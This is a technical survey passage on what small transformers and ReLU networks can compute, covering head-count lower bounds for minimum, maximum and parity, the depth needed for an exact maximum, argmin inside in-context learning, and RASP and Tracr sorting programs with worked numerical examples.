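If the attention weights never fall as the numbers increase, finding the minimum is the hard task. In the list 3, 9, 9, 9, the 3 gets at most a quarter of the attention, but the classifier must answer 3. With n items, one small item must determine the answer even when each of the n − 1 larger ones has at least as much weight, so its value vector has to stand out from theirs. Hsu and Xu show that for each number in the sequence except the largest, there is a vector whose dot product with that number's value vector is 1, and whose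 dot product with the value vector of any larger number in the sequence is below 1/(n − 1) in absolute value. If the weights never rise, the same argument applies to the maximum.

If these small dot products were exactly zero, the N value vectors would be linearly independent and d would have to be at least N. Because they are only small, a value vector can be a combination of the others, but one of the coefficients must be large. Hsu and Xu go through the vectors one at a time and maintain a basis for the span of those seen so far. They add a vector to the basis if it lies outside the current span, which can happen at most d times. Otherwise, they use it to replace the basis vector with the largest coefficient in its expansion, which at least doubles the volume of the box that the basis spans. The limits on length and precision allow at most d(p + log₂ ℓ) doublings. Adding the two counts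 gives N ≤ d(1 + p + log₂ ℓ).

### What a more powerful readout can do

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but real transformers follow attention with a feed-forward layer. Hsu and Xu leave open whether a nonlinear readout could avoid the bound without much larger value vectors or much higher precision, though they do give a bound for smooth readouts. Let Δ be the greatest distance between two value vectors, and let L be the largest factor by which the readout can magnify a difference between inputs. If the readout gives the probability of each answer to within ε, then ΔL ≥ (1 − 2ε)n.

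The argument has two cases. If the 9 has at least as much weight as the 3, we compare the list 3, 9, …, 9 with a list of nines. The outputs differ by at most Δ/n, but the minimum changes from 3 to 9. If the 9 has less weight, we compare 3, …, 3, 9 with a list of threes, and the maximum changes from 9 to 3. In both cases, the readout has to turn a difference of order 1/n into a different answer. For 100,001 items and ε = 0.01, ΔL has to be about 98,000.

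Kajitsuka and Sato (2023) prove in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* that one softmax head between two unrestricted feed-forward networks can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function on a closed and bounded domain. The head computes a fingerprint of the list, which took many layers in the 2019 proof by Yun and colleagues, but the fingerprints of different lists can be extremely close together. Their guaranteed separation contains a factor e^(−c(V + 1)⁴), where V is the number of different items that can occur and c depends on the list length and the spacing of the items. For whole numbers from 1 to 16, this factor is below e^(−80,000). Any useful lower bound on the number of heads must therefore restrict the width, the precision or the readout.

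### Targets that combine several minima

Yu and colleagues restrict the size of the feed-forward network. They consider real-valued targets of the form F(z₁, …, z_D), where F is smooth and each zᵢ is the minimum of some function fᵢ(x) over at least a quarter of the positions. Their simplest example is the sum of the maximum and the minimum, where D = 2. Targets of this form can approximate any continuous function of the list if D is large enough.

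With D heads of width 2, each head can compute one of the minima and the feed-forward network can combine them. The number of parameters needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε^γ, where γ depends on the functions fᵢ and F but not on the length of the list. With only s < D heads of width m, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as 1/ε^k, where

k = (n/4 − s − D + 1) / ((m + 1)s + 1) − 1.

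For two minima and one head of width 2, k is n/16 − 1.5. At n = 1,000 it is 61, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2⁶¹. But with a head of width m = 64, a common size in practice, k drops to 2.8, and from m = 246 onwards the bound is vacuous for a list of this length.

The proof is a counting argument. For each head, Yu and colleagues find an item and position that receive the largest attention weight, and they include all of these items in the list. Since there are fewer heads than minima, the region around at least one minimum contains none of these items. They then vary many items in that region. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with n, but s heads of width m can produce only a limited number of clearly different outputs. Two of the lists must therefore give head outputs within about ε^(k+1) of each other, even though their targets differ by more than 3ε. The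 feed-forward network has to magnify this difference, and it must be large to do so because the theorem limits every weight to between −1 and 1.

The last condition is necessary because the exponential growth in the number of parameters disappears if the weights can be extremely large. The theorem also assumes a two-layer feed-forward network. Allowing up to five layers reduces the exponent to k/4, which still grows in proportion to n.

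A very wide head also avoids the bound. If each position has its own block of the embedding, the value vectors for the example are (7, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4). Uniform attention then outputs (1.75, 0.75, 2.25, 1), which is the whole list divided by 4, and the feed-forward network can compute both the minimum and the maximum from this. The parameter count is again only a fixed power of 1/ε, but the width has to grow in proportion to the length of the list.

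### Does the number of heads matter in trained models?

To test the theory, Yu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on a target with D = 4. Each item was a random vector of four numbers, and the target was the sum of four maxima, each taken along a different fixed direction. They used 8,000 training examples for each list length and gave every head eight coordinates. The table shows the average error on new examples as a fraction of the target's variance.

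| Heads | 8 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.0073 | 0.0147 |
| 3 | 0.00069 | 0.0016 |
| 4 | 0.000061 | 0.0000052 |
| 5 | 0.000034 | 0.0000040 |

At 128 items, the second and third heads each reduce the error by a factor of about ten, and the fourth reduces it by a factor of 300. A fifth makes little difference. The error is larger for 128 items than for 8 with up to three heads, but smaller with four or more. The large drop at four heads also appears when the total width stays at 32, so the extra coordinates don't explain it. In a version with three maxima, the large drop comes at three heads.

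Three heads still leave only 0.16% of the variance unexplained at 128 items, and the error only doubles when the lists become 16 times longer. The exponential bound describes what happens as the permitted error goes to zero, so a rough answer may require fewer heads than there are minima.

Heads in different layers may also substitute for each other. Yu and colleagues conjecture that efficient approximation requires at least D heads in total across all layers. In a two-layer model trained on the sum of four maxima, the error at 128 items was 0.00043 with one head per layer and 0.0000038 with two heads per layer, as the conjecture predicts.

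The evidence from real data is weaker. In one experiment, a two-layer transformer had to pick the relevant passage for a search query from up to 64 candidates in the MS MARCO collection. With 64 candidates, training accuracy rose from 15% with one head to 99% with twelve. Yu and colleagues see a transition near twelve heads, where accuracy stops depending on the number of candidates. But accuracy at that point is above 99% for every list length, so it has little room to vary. Each additional head also added 32 coordinates, which made the whole network larger.

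The additional heads did not improve accuracy on new queries. With 64 candidates, it was 13% with one head and 9% with twelve. A four-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, showed a similar gap between training data and new images. For the longest inputs, training accuracy rose from 40% with one head to nearly 100% with 24. Accuracy on new images peaked at 56% with eight heads and fell to 48% with 24. In these experiments, larger multi-head models fit their training data better, but that isn't evidence that the tasks have an intrinsic number of minima.

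### Exact head counts for XOR and parity

For two bits, the minimum is AND, the maximum is OR, and the difference between them is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Viswanathan (2026), in *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR*, shows that one head with a linear readout can compute AND or OR but not XOR. If we ignore positions, a head outputs the value vector v₀ for the input 00, v₁ for 11, and a point on the line segment between v₀ and v₁ for 01 and 10. A linear threshold that outputs 0 at both ends of a segment also outputs 0 everywhere between them, however many coordinates the vectors have. With two heads, one can compute OR and the other AND, and the readout can subtract AND from OR to get XOR.

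This limit is stricter than the one for minimum and maximum, where long value vectors could make up for the missing head. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) extends the stricter limit to parity, the XOR of any number of bits. A single attention layer with k heads and a linear readout can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, even with position embeddings, unlimited width and unlimited precision.

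In the proof, each head's contribution to the decision is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of terms that each depend on at most one bit. Multiplying by all the denominators, which are positive, turns the decision into the sign of a sum of products with k factors. With k + 1 bits, every product leaves out at least one bit. The total of this sum over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd parity, is zero, because flipping the bit that a product leaves out reverses its sign without changing its size. But if the layer computed parity correctly, no input would contribute a negative amount and some would contribute a positive amount, so the total would be positive.

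To compute parity with k heads, let c be the number of 1s. By giving 1s more weight than 0s, head j can make its softmax denominator equal to c + j. For two bits, the readout can then compute

1 + 3.75/(c + 1) − 8.75/(c + 2),

which is 0.375 for c = 0, −0.042 for c = 1 and 0.0625 for c = 2. The sign gives the parity. For larger k the construction becomes delicate. With ten bits, the corresponding expression is about 0.18 when there are no 1s and about −3 × 10⁻⁸ when there are seven.

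Parity is far from the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues show that 2ⁿ heads can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits, and that almost all such functions need on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads or more. No one has yet found a specific natural function that needs exponentially many heads.

Adding a feed-forward layer of fixed size after the attention doesn't let a one-layer transformer compute parity on long inputs. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that two is the minimum number of layers for computing parity at every length. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that alter the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits this is n, since every change alters the answer, while for a one-layer transformer it grows only about as fast as √n.

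A readout that becomes more complex as n grows can replace some of the heads. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) shows that if the readout is a ratio of polynomials, the number of heads times the degree must be at least n/4. For readouts that take the sign of a polynomial, Hsu and Xu show that without position embeddings this product must be at least n, and that any combination that reaches n is enough. The product must reach n because H heads followed by a polynomial of degree D amount to a polynomial of degree at most HD in the input bits, and parity requires degree n, since the sign has to change each time the number of 1s goes up by one. For 100 bits, ten heads and a polynomial of degree 10 can compute parity, but nine heads and a polynomial of degree 11 cannot.

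## What the feed-forward layer adds

An attention head can bring several numbers to one position, but all it can do with them is average them. The feed-forward layer can compare them once they are there. For example, it can find the smaller of two numbers with

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

The minimum of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). For a = 7 and b = 3 this gives 7 − 4 = 3, and for a = 3 and b = 7 it gives 3 − 0 = 3. The a outside the ReLU needs no extra hidden units if the running sum already holds it. Otherwise two more hidden units can supply it, since a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a). The maximum is b + ReLU(a − b).

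Two hidden units make a threshold. The function

(ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(x − c − δ)) / δ

is 0 up to c, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from c + δ onwards. With x = a − b, c = 0 and δ = 1, it compares two whole numbers: the output is exactly 1 if a > b and exactly 0 otherwise. For real numbers, there is always a stretch of width δ where the output is neither 0 nor 1, and narrowing it takes weights of size 1/δ. No ReLU network can remove this stretch entirely, because ReLU networks compute continuous functions and a true threshold jumps.

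Two more units make an if-then-else. If p, x and y are bits, then ReLU(x + p − 1) + ReLU(y − p) equals x when p = 1 and y when p = 0. For numbers x and y between 0 and B, the formula becomes

ReLU(x − B(1 − p)) + ReLU(y − Bp).

Combining the switch with the comparison gives the argmin of two items. For 7 at position 1 and 3 at position 2, the comparison gives p = 1, so the switch returns 2. This takes two feed-forward layers because the comparison must compute p before the switch can use it.

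The switch can return the wrong value if the bit is inexact. When p = 0.9, it returns 1.6 instead of 2 with B = 4, and 0 with B = 1,000.

### Hardening

Softmax attention never produces exact bits, so constructions often clean up its output with thresholds. This step is known as hardening.

Suppose a head looks for the smallest item of 7, 3, 9, 4 with the scores −x and β = 1. If the values are the positions 1, 2, 3, 4, the head outputs 2.52, which rounds to 3, the position of the largest item. If each value is instead a one-hot code for the position, the head outputs the attention weights themselves:

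(0.013, 0.720, 0.002, 0.265).

The feed-forward layer can apply a threshold to each coordinate. With c = 0.4 and δ = 0.2, the threshold is 5·ReLU(z − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(z − 0.6). It turns 0.720 into 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 and the other three coordinates into 0. The result is exactly (0, 1, 0, 0), which later layers can use as if the head had used hard attention.

The head therefore needs to put only 60% of its weight on the right item. By the worst-case condition for sharpness, this takes βγ of about 7.3 for a thousand items, compared with 11.5 for 99%. But β still has to grow with the length of the list. If the top weight drops below 40%, the layer outputs only zeros. Hardening also costs one coordinate and two hidden units for every possible answer, and it doesn't break ties: two items with half the weight each keep the value 1/2. (Trained models sometimes harden their attention outputs too, as a later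 section describes.)

### The maximum of n numbers without attention

If all n numbers are already at one position, a ReLU network can find the largest without any attention. The obvious method is a knockout tournament:

```
7 ──┐
    ├── 7 ──┐
3 ──┘       │
            ├── 9
9 ──┐       │
    ├── 9 ──┘
4 ──┘
```

Each round takes one hidden layer, so n numbers take log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. The example takes 2 layers, and a million numbers take 20. Each match takes three hidden units, so the whole network is small.

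A single hidden layer of ReLU units can't exactly compute the maximum of even three numbers, as Mukherjee and Basu showed in 2017. Each unit puts a crease in the function along an entire hyperplane, and the crease is equally sharp everywhere on it. The maximum of three numbers has a crease where the first two are equal, but only while the third is smaller. A single hidden layer can't make a crease that stops where the third number becomes the largest.

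In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that every ReLU network needs at least as many layers as the tournament. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved this in 2023 for networks with integer weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert then proved a weaker bound for fractional weights. If a prime p divides none of the weights' denominators, the network needs at least log_p n hidden layers. For decimal fractions, whose denominators have no prime factors other than 2 and 5, p can be 3, so the bound is log₃ n.

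The conjecture turned out to be false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, found a network with two hidden layers for the maximum of five numbers, where the tournament needs three. It combines nine terms, each of which takes two layers. One of them is

max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) ).

The network adds five terms, subtracts the other four and halves the result. For the numbers 7, 3, 9, 4, 5, the five terms are 16, 13, 18, 13 and 13, and the other four are 16, 13, 13 and 13. The difference is 73 − 55 = 18, half of which is 9. For any input, the terms cancel until only one is left, which equals twice the largest number. Bakaev and colleagues apply this method repeatedly to compute the maximum of n numbers with log₃(n − 2) hidden layers, rounded up, plus one. For a million numbers, that is 14 layers instead of 20, and the number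 of units still grows linearly with n.

Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, searched for similar formulas by computer. Each of their building blocks is the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima. Since the order of the inputs doesn't affect the maximum, they could average each block over all orderings and check the formula only on sorted lists. On a sorted list, every pairwise maximum is the later of the two numbers, so the search reduces to a finite system of linear equations. They solved it for up to twelve numbers. The table shows how many numbers each method can handle.

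| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) settled the question by proving that two hidden layers are enough for any n. The proof translates functions into shapes. The maximum of n numbers corresponds to a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, with one corner for each number. Adding two functions corresponds to adding their shapes point by point, and taking their maximum corresponds to the smallest convex shape that contains both. One hidden layer can make parallelepipeds, and a second can join a parallelepiped to a point to make a slanted pyramid. A signed sum of such pyramids equals n! copies of the simplex, apart from flatter pieces. These pieces correspond to maxima of fewer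 numbers, so the proof handles them by induction. AI models supplied parts of the argument, and Claude Code wrote a computer-checkable version of one of the two proofs in the paper.

### What two layers cost

The n! means the network has to divide by n!, and some division of this kind is unavoidable. For every prime p below √n, a two-layer network needs at least one weight whose denominator is divisible by p, because otherwise the bound for fractions would require more than two layers. Computers normally store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2, so the log₃ n bound applies to them. With such weights, no network with two hidden layers can compute the exact maximum of ten or more numbers. The 2025 construction uses only binary fractions and is within one layer of the best possible depth for them.

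The tournament still uses the fewest possible hidden layers when weights must be integers. In *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, Myrisiotis (2026) states that K hidden layers with integer weights can compute the maximum of n numbers if and only if n ≤ 2^K. In *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, Cheng (2026) shows that two such layers can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, but not the maximum itself, so only a final division by two is missing. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple that works is either two or six.

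The bigger drawback is width. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a direct construction that, for ten numbers, uses 56 units in the first hidden layer and allows for about 1.25 trillion in the second. The tournament handles ten numbers with four layers and about 30 units in total.

Much smaller two-layer networks may exist. For six numbers, the general construction has widths of 22 and 315,872, while *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a network with widths of 17 and 41. No known two-layer construction has a total size polynomial in n, but Myrisiotis achieves polynomial size with a depth of order log n/log log n, slightly less than logarithmic.

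*A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a width of at least about n²/8 to compute the maximum of n numbers. The maximum has a crease for every pair of numbers that can tie for first place. If the first layer is too narrow, a theorem about graphs implies that there are three numbers for which it makes none of the three creases. With the other numbers fixed at suitable values, the first layer is linear in these three, so the second layer would have to compute their maximum on its own, which is impossible. For a million numbers, the bound is 125 billion units. With three hidden layers, Safran's bound drops to ten million, compared with about 1.5 million units in the tournament's widest layer.

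Zimmermann's first layer is about as narrow as possible. No one has proved that the second layer's width must grow with n, so the width known to be necessary is far less than the width known to be sufficient.

### Why attention doesn't need the depth

A single attention head doesn't need the tournament because softmax divides each weight by the total, so every item is compared with all the others at once. A ReLU network can compute only piecewise linear functions, so it has to build this comparison from many small ones. The network also needs more inputs as the list grows, whereas the head's matrices stay the same size.

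The comparison somewhat favors softmax, because the depth bounds for ReLU networks apply to exact answers and softmax gives only approximate ones. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can also approximate the maximum on a bounded range as closely as desired, if the layer is wide enough. But for whole numbers without ties, softmax followed by hardening gives the exact argmin, provided β grows like ln n.

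Approximation without attention still requires more parameters as n grows. In the construction by Yu and colleagues that copies the whole list into one vector, the feed-forward network needs on the order of n/ε parameters for the minimum-like step alone.

### Argmin inside a larger procedure

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) use an approximate argmin to choose between prediction methods. Their transformer receives a list of examples, each a vector x with a label y, followed by a new x whose label is missing. It fits K methods to some of the examples and tests them on the rest. It then predicts the missing label with a method whose validation loss, the average error on the test examples, is within γ of the lowest. The K methods could be ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) at K penalty strengths.

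The first and largest group of layers fits the methods, with each layer taking one step of gradient descent on a coefficient vector w. For squared error, the step requires the average of (w·xⱼ − yⱼ)xⱼ over the examples. An attention head could compute this average by using the prediction error as the weight and xⱼ as the value. Softmax can't produce those weights because errors can be negative and don't add up to 1, so Bai and colleagues use ReLU attention, in which position j gets the weight ReLU(sⱼ) divided by the length of the input. Two heads with opposite signs then produce ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, which is the prediction error.

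Ridge regression needs at most three heads per layer. The number of layers grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks, but it is proportional to the condition number κ, which measures how unevenly the data spread in different directions. For κ = 10 and an error of a thousandth of the largest possible prediction, the formula gives 140 layers. The K methods can run in parallel in separate heads and coordinates.

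The next step is to compute the K validation losses. ReLU attention can do this too, because it can average any loss that is a sum of ReLUs of the prediction and the label, and such sums can approximate any reasonably smooth loss.

This leaves an argmin over K numbers ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K that are now at the same position. One way to do it with the circuits above is to give method k the credit

rₖ = ReLU(1 − (1/γ) · Σⱼ ReLU(ℓₖ − ℓⱼ)).

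The best method gets a credit of 1, and any method worse by γ or more gets 0. The next layer adds up the credits in order, capping the running total at 1, and each method's share is the amount it adds to this capped total. The shares add up to 1, and ReLU attention can multiply them by the predictions.

With γ = 0.05 and losses of 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, the second method gets a share of 1. If the losses are instead 0.31, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7, the credits are 0.8, 1, 0 and 0, so the first method gets a share of 0.8 and the second gets the remaining 0.2. The output is then a blend of two methods whose losses are both within γ of the lowest. If the loss is convex, the blend's loss is also within γ of the lowest.

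The tolerance γ makes this possible with so few layers. An exact argmin jumps when two losses cross, which a continuous network can't reproduce. Allowing near-ties to blend removes the jump, and the network can compare all pairs of losses at once instead of in successive rounds.

Bai and colleagues also describe a simpler mechanism that chooses a method before fitting anything. For example, it can use summary statistics of the input to determine whether the task is regression or classification.

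The researchers trained standard transformers on linear regression data with noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, which require different ridge penalties. A model trained on both came close to the lowest possible error on each. After 20 examples, it did better across the two tasks than ridge regression with any fixed penalty. Models trained on only one noise level did well on that level and worse on the other. The model trained on both clearly adapts to its input, but it may be estimating the noise directly rather than comparing validation losses.

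The proof doesn't carry over directly to ordinary transformers because it relies on ReLU attention. Bai and colleagues say they chose ReLU for technical convenience and cite experiments in which it matched softmax on many language tasks. In their 2025 work on universal approximation, Hu and colleagues showed that softmax attention alone can also approximate various statistical methods on examples in its input.

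## Sorting a whole list at once by counting ranks

Finding the smallest item takes one selection. Sorting n items takes n selections, one for each place in the output, but a transformer can make them all at the same time because an item's rank determines its place. If exactly two items are smaller than 7, then 7 belongs in third place, whatever the order of the other items. One layer can therefore compute all the ranks and the next can put every item in its place, so two layers are enough for a list of any length.

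### RASP and its sorting program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav wrote this procedure as a short program in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). They used RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which they designed so that each instruction corresponds to part of a transformer. A RASP program starts with two sequences and builds new sequences of the same length from them. The sequence `tokens` holds the items, and `indices` holds 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1.

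| Instruction | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise operations, such as `indices + 1` | Compute at each position separately | Feed-forward layer |
| `select` | Compares every key with every query and marks the pairs that pass a test | Attention weights |
| `aggregate` | Averages the values that each position has selected | Output of an attention head |
| `selector_width` | Counts how many values each position has selected | One or two heads, then a feed-forward layer |

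RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, and each test in a `select` involves only two positions. These restrictions make it easy to work out how many layers and heads are enough for a program. Each `aggregate` needs a head in a later layer than the layers that produce its inputs.

If all items differ, four lines sort the list:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank    = selector_width(smaller)
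fetch   = select(rank, indices, ==)
output  = aggregate(fetch, tokens)
```

The first two lines form the first layer, in which each position selects the items smaller than its own and counts them. The last two lines form the second layer, a lookup by content in which the query is an output position, the key is a rank, and the value is the item.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 7 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
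| Smaller items | 3, 4 | none | 7, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Rank | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Item whose rank equals the index | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The program can also sort one sequence by another. If the tokens are prices and the last line fetches product codes instead, the output lists the products from cheapest to most expensive.

The short version fails when the list contains equal items. For the list 7, 3, 9, 3, the ranks are 2, 0, 3, 0. No item has rank 1, so the second place in the output stays empty. Weiss and colleagues therefore let each position also select equal items that come earlier in the list. The first 3 then keeps rank 0, the second 3 gets rank 1, and the output is 3, 3, 7, 9. Equal items stay in their original order, which matters if each has a different product code attached.

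### Counting with an average

`selector_width` looks like a basic operation in RASP, but an attention head can't count directly because its weights add up to 1. If a head averages the value 1 over the items smaller than 7, the result is 1 whether there are two such items or two hundred. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan et al., 2024) points out that a transformer without position information therefore can't distinguish a list from the same list written twice, even though every count has doubled.

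The usual remedy is to add an extra token at the beginning of the input. The head always selects this token and the w items it is counting, and gives them all equal weight. If the value is 1 at the extra token and 0 everywhere else, the output is 1/(1 + w). For the items 7, 3, 9, 4, the outputs are 1/3, 1, 1/4 and 1/2. The feed-forward layer then computes w = 1/x − 1, which gives the ranks 2, 0, 3, 1. Without an extra token, the first item can serve the same purpose, but a second head must check whether that item belongs in the count.

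High counts produce fractions that are very close together. In a list of 1,000 items, the two largest have ranks 998 and 999, so the head outputs 1/999 and 1/1,000. These differ by about a millionth, so telling them apart takes about 20 binary digits after the point. Methods that store a count as w/n need only about 10 digits for the same list, because neighbouring fractions differ by 1/n. In both cases the number of digits must grow in proportion to log n.

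The inverse temperature β also has to grow with the list length n. If selected items score 1 and all others score 0, the others together add at most ne^(−β) to the apparent count. Setting β to ln(2n) keeps this error at or below one half, so β is about 7.6 for a thousand items and 14.5 for a million.

The division step takes the most computation. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a feed-forward layer needs a width of order n to compute 1/x accurately enough to distinguish all counts up to n, because the curve 1/x bends too much for a few linear pieces to approximate it closely.

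A second attention layer can replace the wide feed-forward layer. Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, in *Transformers as Transducers*, use this method in S-RASP, a variant of RASP that can compute prefix sums (running totals). Suppose we mark the items of 7, 3, 9, 4 that are smaller than 8, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. At the third item the running total is 2. A uniform head there averages over three items and one extra position, so it outputs 2/4. The next layer gives position j the score

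2 · (2/4) · j − (1/4) · j² = (4j − j²)/4,

which is highest at j = 2. This is the parabola lookup again, with everything divided by 4. The unwanted factor shrinks all the scores but doesn't change which is highest, so the head finds position 2 and copies its number. Strobl and colleagues store numbers as fractions of n, which makes the margin as small as about 1/n³. They assume average-hard attention, so the small margin doesn't matter.

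S-RASP can't express the rank program directly, because its attention can test whether two integers are equal but not which is larger. S-RASP can still sort a string over a fixed alphabet. For a string of a's and b's, for example, a prefix sum counts the a's and a lookup sends the total to every position. Each position then outputs a if its index is below the total and b otherwise.

Transformers can learn the extra-token method through training. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to report how often each item occurs in a list of ten, with 32 possible items. With an extra token, the best of their models with only two hidden units reached 99.9% accuracy. Its attention weight on the extra token varied with the count, and the feed-forward layer predicted the count from that weight. Without the token, softmax models came close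 to 100% only when the embedding dimension and the number of hidden units both exceeded 32.

Using two hidden units is consistent with the lower bound on width because the models in this experiment don't have to convert 1/(1 + w) into the number w. They have a separate output for each possible count and return the count whose output is highest. A sorting network needs the rank in a form that the next layer can match with a position.

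### The cost of "smaller than"

The first line of the rank program is also harder to implement than it looks. To count correctly, a head must give all smaller items the same weight. Finding a minimum is much easier, because the score −x can keep rising as the items get smaller. If we used that score for counting, the head at the 9 in the example would put nearly all its weight on the 3 and hardly any on the 4 and the 7.

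Suppose the items are whole numbers from 1 to M. We write the scores in a table with a row for each query and a column for each key. In every row, all keys smaller than the query have the same score as the extra token. We subtract this score from the whole row. Every entry to the left of the diagonal is then zero, and every entry on the diagonal is negative, because an item isn't smaller than itself. The new table is triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so it has rank M. The subtraction changes the rank by at most one, so the original table has rank at least M − 1.

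The table's matrix rank can't exceed the number of coordinates in the queries and keys, so the comparison needs at least M − 1 coordinates. That is nine for the ten digits but more than four billion for 32-bit numbers. This bound assumes exactly equal weights. Softmax may need fewer coordinates, because slightly unequal weights would also give an item's correct rank in the list after rounding, but the weights must be closer to equal as the list grows.

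### From program to weights

The original RASP compiler reports only how many layers and heads a program needs. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that produces the actual weights of a standard transformer without layer normalisation. They wanted networks with a known mechanism for testing interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a network is computing.

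Tracr's sorting network has two layers. For each item, the first attention layer and the first feed-forward layer count how many items are smaller, which gives the item's target position. The second attention layer moves the items to their target positions, and the second feed-forward layer does nothing.

The scores are small numbers such as 0 and 1, and Tracr multiplies them by an inverse temperature of 100. By the estimate above, this is enough to count in lists of up to about 10⁴³ items.

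The networks are wide because each variable has its own coordinates in every layer, even when only one layer uses it. Items, positions and target positions all have one-hot codes, so a sorting network for M possible items and n positions has roughly 2M + 2n coordinates. Sorting four digits takes about 30 coordinates, and sorting a thousand items with a thousand possible values takes about 4,000. A program that only computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to "x" compiles to a network with 14 coordinates, 12 of them for the input, when the alphabet is tiny and the maximum length is five.

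Much of this space is unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and trained only a matrix that compresses the coordinates into fewer dimensions. This reduced the fraction program from 14 coordinates to six without hurting its performance. A compressed sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its internal vectors no longer closely matched the original ones. It encoded the target position as a single number instead of a one-hot vector.

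Tracr can't compile the tie-breaking rule in its original form, because the rule joins two tests with "or". In a single head, the scores for different tests add up. Suppose a key gets two points for being smaller than the query, one for being equal and one for coming earlier. Every item that should be counted then has at least two points, and the rest have at most one. But smaller items that also come earlier have three points, and with a large β they get almost all the attention weight. In the list 7, 3, 9, 3, the count for the 9 would include the 7 and the first 3 but leave out the last 3.

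Lindner and colleagues prove that this difficulty arises whenever the two tests use separately stored information, except for some very restricted tests. Their sorting program instead adds a small multiple of each item's position to the item. With a multiple of 0.1, the list 7, 3, 9, 3 becomes 7.1, 3.2, 9.3, 3.4, which has no ties. However, this can produce up to M × n different values, and each needs its own coordinate in a one-hot code.

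### Sorting from a histogram

If the alphabet is small, one layer can sort a list without comparing any items. A uniform head can give every position the histogram this requires, which is the same histogram used to find both the minimum and the maximum with a single head.

Each position can then compute its own output. Let C(v) be the fraction of items that are at most v. The item in place i of the sorted list is the smallest v for which C(v) is at least i/n. For digits, this equals the number of values v from 0 to 9 with C(v) < i/n. For third place in a list of four, i/n is 3/4. If C(v) is 0 for the digits 0 to 2, 1/4 for 3, and 1/2 for 4, 5 and 6, then seven digits have C(v) below 3/4 and the output is 7.

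The feed-forward layer can do this with one threshold per possible item, using 2M hidden units in total. The fractions are multiples of 1/n, so the thresholds need weights of size n. Precision still has to grow like log n, but the method needs no inverse temperature and handles duplicates.

This method returns the items in sorted order but can't move other data attached to them. The histogram records that the list contains a 7, but not which position it came from. To sort product codes by price, the network still needs something like the two-layer program.

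The histogram also needs an embedding dimension of at least M. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when there are at least twice as many possible items as dimensions, the items' codes overlap enough to make the histogram's counts wrong by order √n on some inputs. They also trained transformers with embedding dimensions of 16, 32 and 64 to count every item in lists of length 50 to 200. The relative error rose gradually as the vocabulary grew, until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Larger dimensions, more layers and more heads delayed this but did not prevent it.

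Yehudai and colleagues found similar weaknesses in four language models with two to four billion parameters when the models had to state a count without intermediate steps. Errors grew with the length of the list. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which were trained heavily on code, mathematics or synthetic data, did much better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

### What training found

Weiss and colleagues tested whether transformers of the size that RASP predicts for a task can learn it. For sorting, they used an alphabet of 100 symbols, lists of up to 100 items and 50,000 training examples. The networks had an embedding dimension of 256. They trained four transformers of each size, then repeated the experiment with one layer fewer. They also tried doubling the number of heads and the embedding dimension to compensate for the missing layer.

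| Task | Predicted layers and heads | Accuracy at that size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 2 and 1 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Reversing the list | 2 and 1 | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Counting distinct items that share an item's frequency | 2 and 2 | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
| Listing items by frequency | 3 and 2 | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% |

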